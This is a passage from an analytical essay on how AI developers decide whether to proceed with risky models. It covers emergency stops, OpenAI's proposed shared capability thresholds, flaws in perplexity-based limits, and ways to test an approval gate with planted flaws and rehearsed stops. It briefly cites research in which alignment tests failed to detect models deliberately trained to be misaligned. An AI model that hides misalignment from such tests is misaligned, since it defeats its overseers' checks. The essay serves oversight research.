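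A supervisor with a short emergency stop and a short list of actions seems the most valuable of these additions, because it is the only one that still works when the company's leaders are determined to proceed. Nobody has tried it at an AI developer, so the case for it still rests on analogy. It also doesn't improve v, so it wouldn't help with warning signs that nobody understands.

### Thresholds for every developer

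On 30 November OpenAI proposed a different way to make refusal easier. In *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. They want all developers to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass agreed thresholds. According to A News, the first threshold would depend on whether developers can reliably monitor a model's behaviour.

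Shared thresholds could raise r and h at every company by making delays less damaging to the company. In the earlier example, competition made delays so damaging that the gate was no longer worth having. If all the main rivals had to wait at the same point, most of that extra damage would disappear.

According to InfoCom, the proposal doesn't yet settle how to enforce the limits or what part governments would play. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed "common limits" a week earlier, but Business Standard's *OpenAI's chief scientist proposes industry limits on AI development* says he didn't specify what the first limit should be or when it should start.

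Pachocki named a range of log-perplexity to watch, about 0.68 to 0.7, where he expects new transformative abilities (quoted in Davidmanheim, 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). If he is using natural logarithms, as is usual, that is a perplexity of about 2, roughly what a model would score if it always gave the correct next token a probability of one half.

Davidmanheim objects that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers their perplexity per token. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss (the sum of the log-perplexity over all tokens) of 105. One divides the passage into 140 tokens and scores 105/140 = 0.75, while the other divides it into 182 and scores 105/182 ≈ 0.58. Lower scores are supposed to mean a more capable model, so a limit of 0.70 would stop only the second model's developer.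 Dividing the loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would fix this, but developers would still have to agree on the test text and keep it out of their training data.

The blind spot for reasoning methods is large. As thezvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, OpenAI's published figures show little difference in perplexity between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which are almost three years apart. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from later training and reasoning, so a limit based on perplexity alone would have let nearly all of it through. Perplexity also has a floor, because no model can predict text perfectly, but nobody knows where it is. According to Mint's *Explained*, Pachocki expects smaller improvements in perplexity to bring larger leaps in ability near that floor, so the thresholds would need to be closer together there.

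These problems don't rule out the idea, since OpenAI wants to use other evaluations as well. But somebody will still have to look at mixed results and decide whether a developer has met the standard. If each developer's own approver makes that decision, the least careful company will probably apply the shared threshold most leniently.

### Testing the gate

A developer can measure all four factors by planting known flaws at different stages. Suppose Tarn plants 20 flaws in models and test environments over a year. Its testers find 12 of them. Ten of those appear in the evidence packages that reach Pryce, she refuses approval for seven, and six refusals hold. The results are:

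- v = 12/20 = 0.60
- d = 10/12 ≈ 0.83
- r = 7/10 = 0.70
- h = 6/7 ≈ 0.86

Overall, Tarn stopped 6 of the 20 planted flaws, or 30%. Testing missed eight and Pryce let through only three, so Tarn should improve its tests before it replaces its approver. With so few planted flaws, the true overall rate could plausibly be anywhere from 12% to 54%. Tarn would need several years or many smaller decisions to detect anything but a large change.

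Researchers have already run one version of the first step. Pistillo and colleagues report that standard alignment tests recently failed to distinguish ordinary models from models that researchers deliberately trained to be misaligned, including one called "Hacker-Opus". For such flaws, v may be very low, and no change to the approver's powers would compensate for that.

Planted flaws should look like real ones, and the approver should not be warned about them. A few people outside her team need to know about each flaw so that they can stop the project if she approves it. The exercise takes staff time and loses some goodwill. A company could easily inflate its score by planting obvious errors, so an outsider should choose the flaws.

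Rehearsed refusals test h. On an unannounced day, Pryce orders a real training run to stop, and an observer times how long it takes and notes whether anyone tries to get around her. Pausing 20,000 chips for an hour would cost about $40,000. The rehearsal would reveal a broken switch or a team that doesn't know whose orders to follow. It would reveal less about how people act under pressure, because everyone soon learns that the run will resume. Rosenbacke and colleagues ask developers to disclose a stop they have used or tested under independent observation, or to state that they have done neither.

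Developers can also count the decisions that changed after a challenge. If staff at Tarn challenged 30 decisions last year and 12 changed, people there are probably listening to each other. The company should also describe the changes, because delaying a launch for more tests is very different from correcting a paragraph in the evidence package. Teams could inflate the count by leaving in a small fault for the reviewer to find.

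The number of stops is much easier to count, but it can mislead. In an invented comparison, two companies each consider 100 projects:

| | Flawed projects | Flawed projects stopped | Sound projects stopped | Total stops | Flawed projects that went ahead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First company | 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 | 14 |
| Second company | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first company has five times as many stops because its engineers produce more flawed projects. It still let 14 of them through, so the higher count doesn't show that its gate is stricter. A third company might report no stops at all, either because staff fix every serious flaw before it reaches the gate or because the approver signs everything she receives. Outsiders could tell these two cases apart only if the company also published how many planted flaws she had caught.
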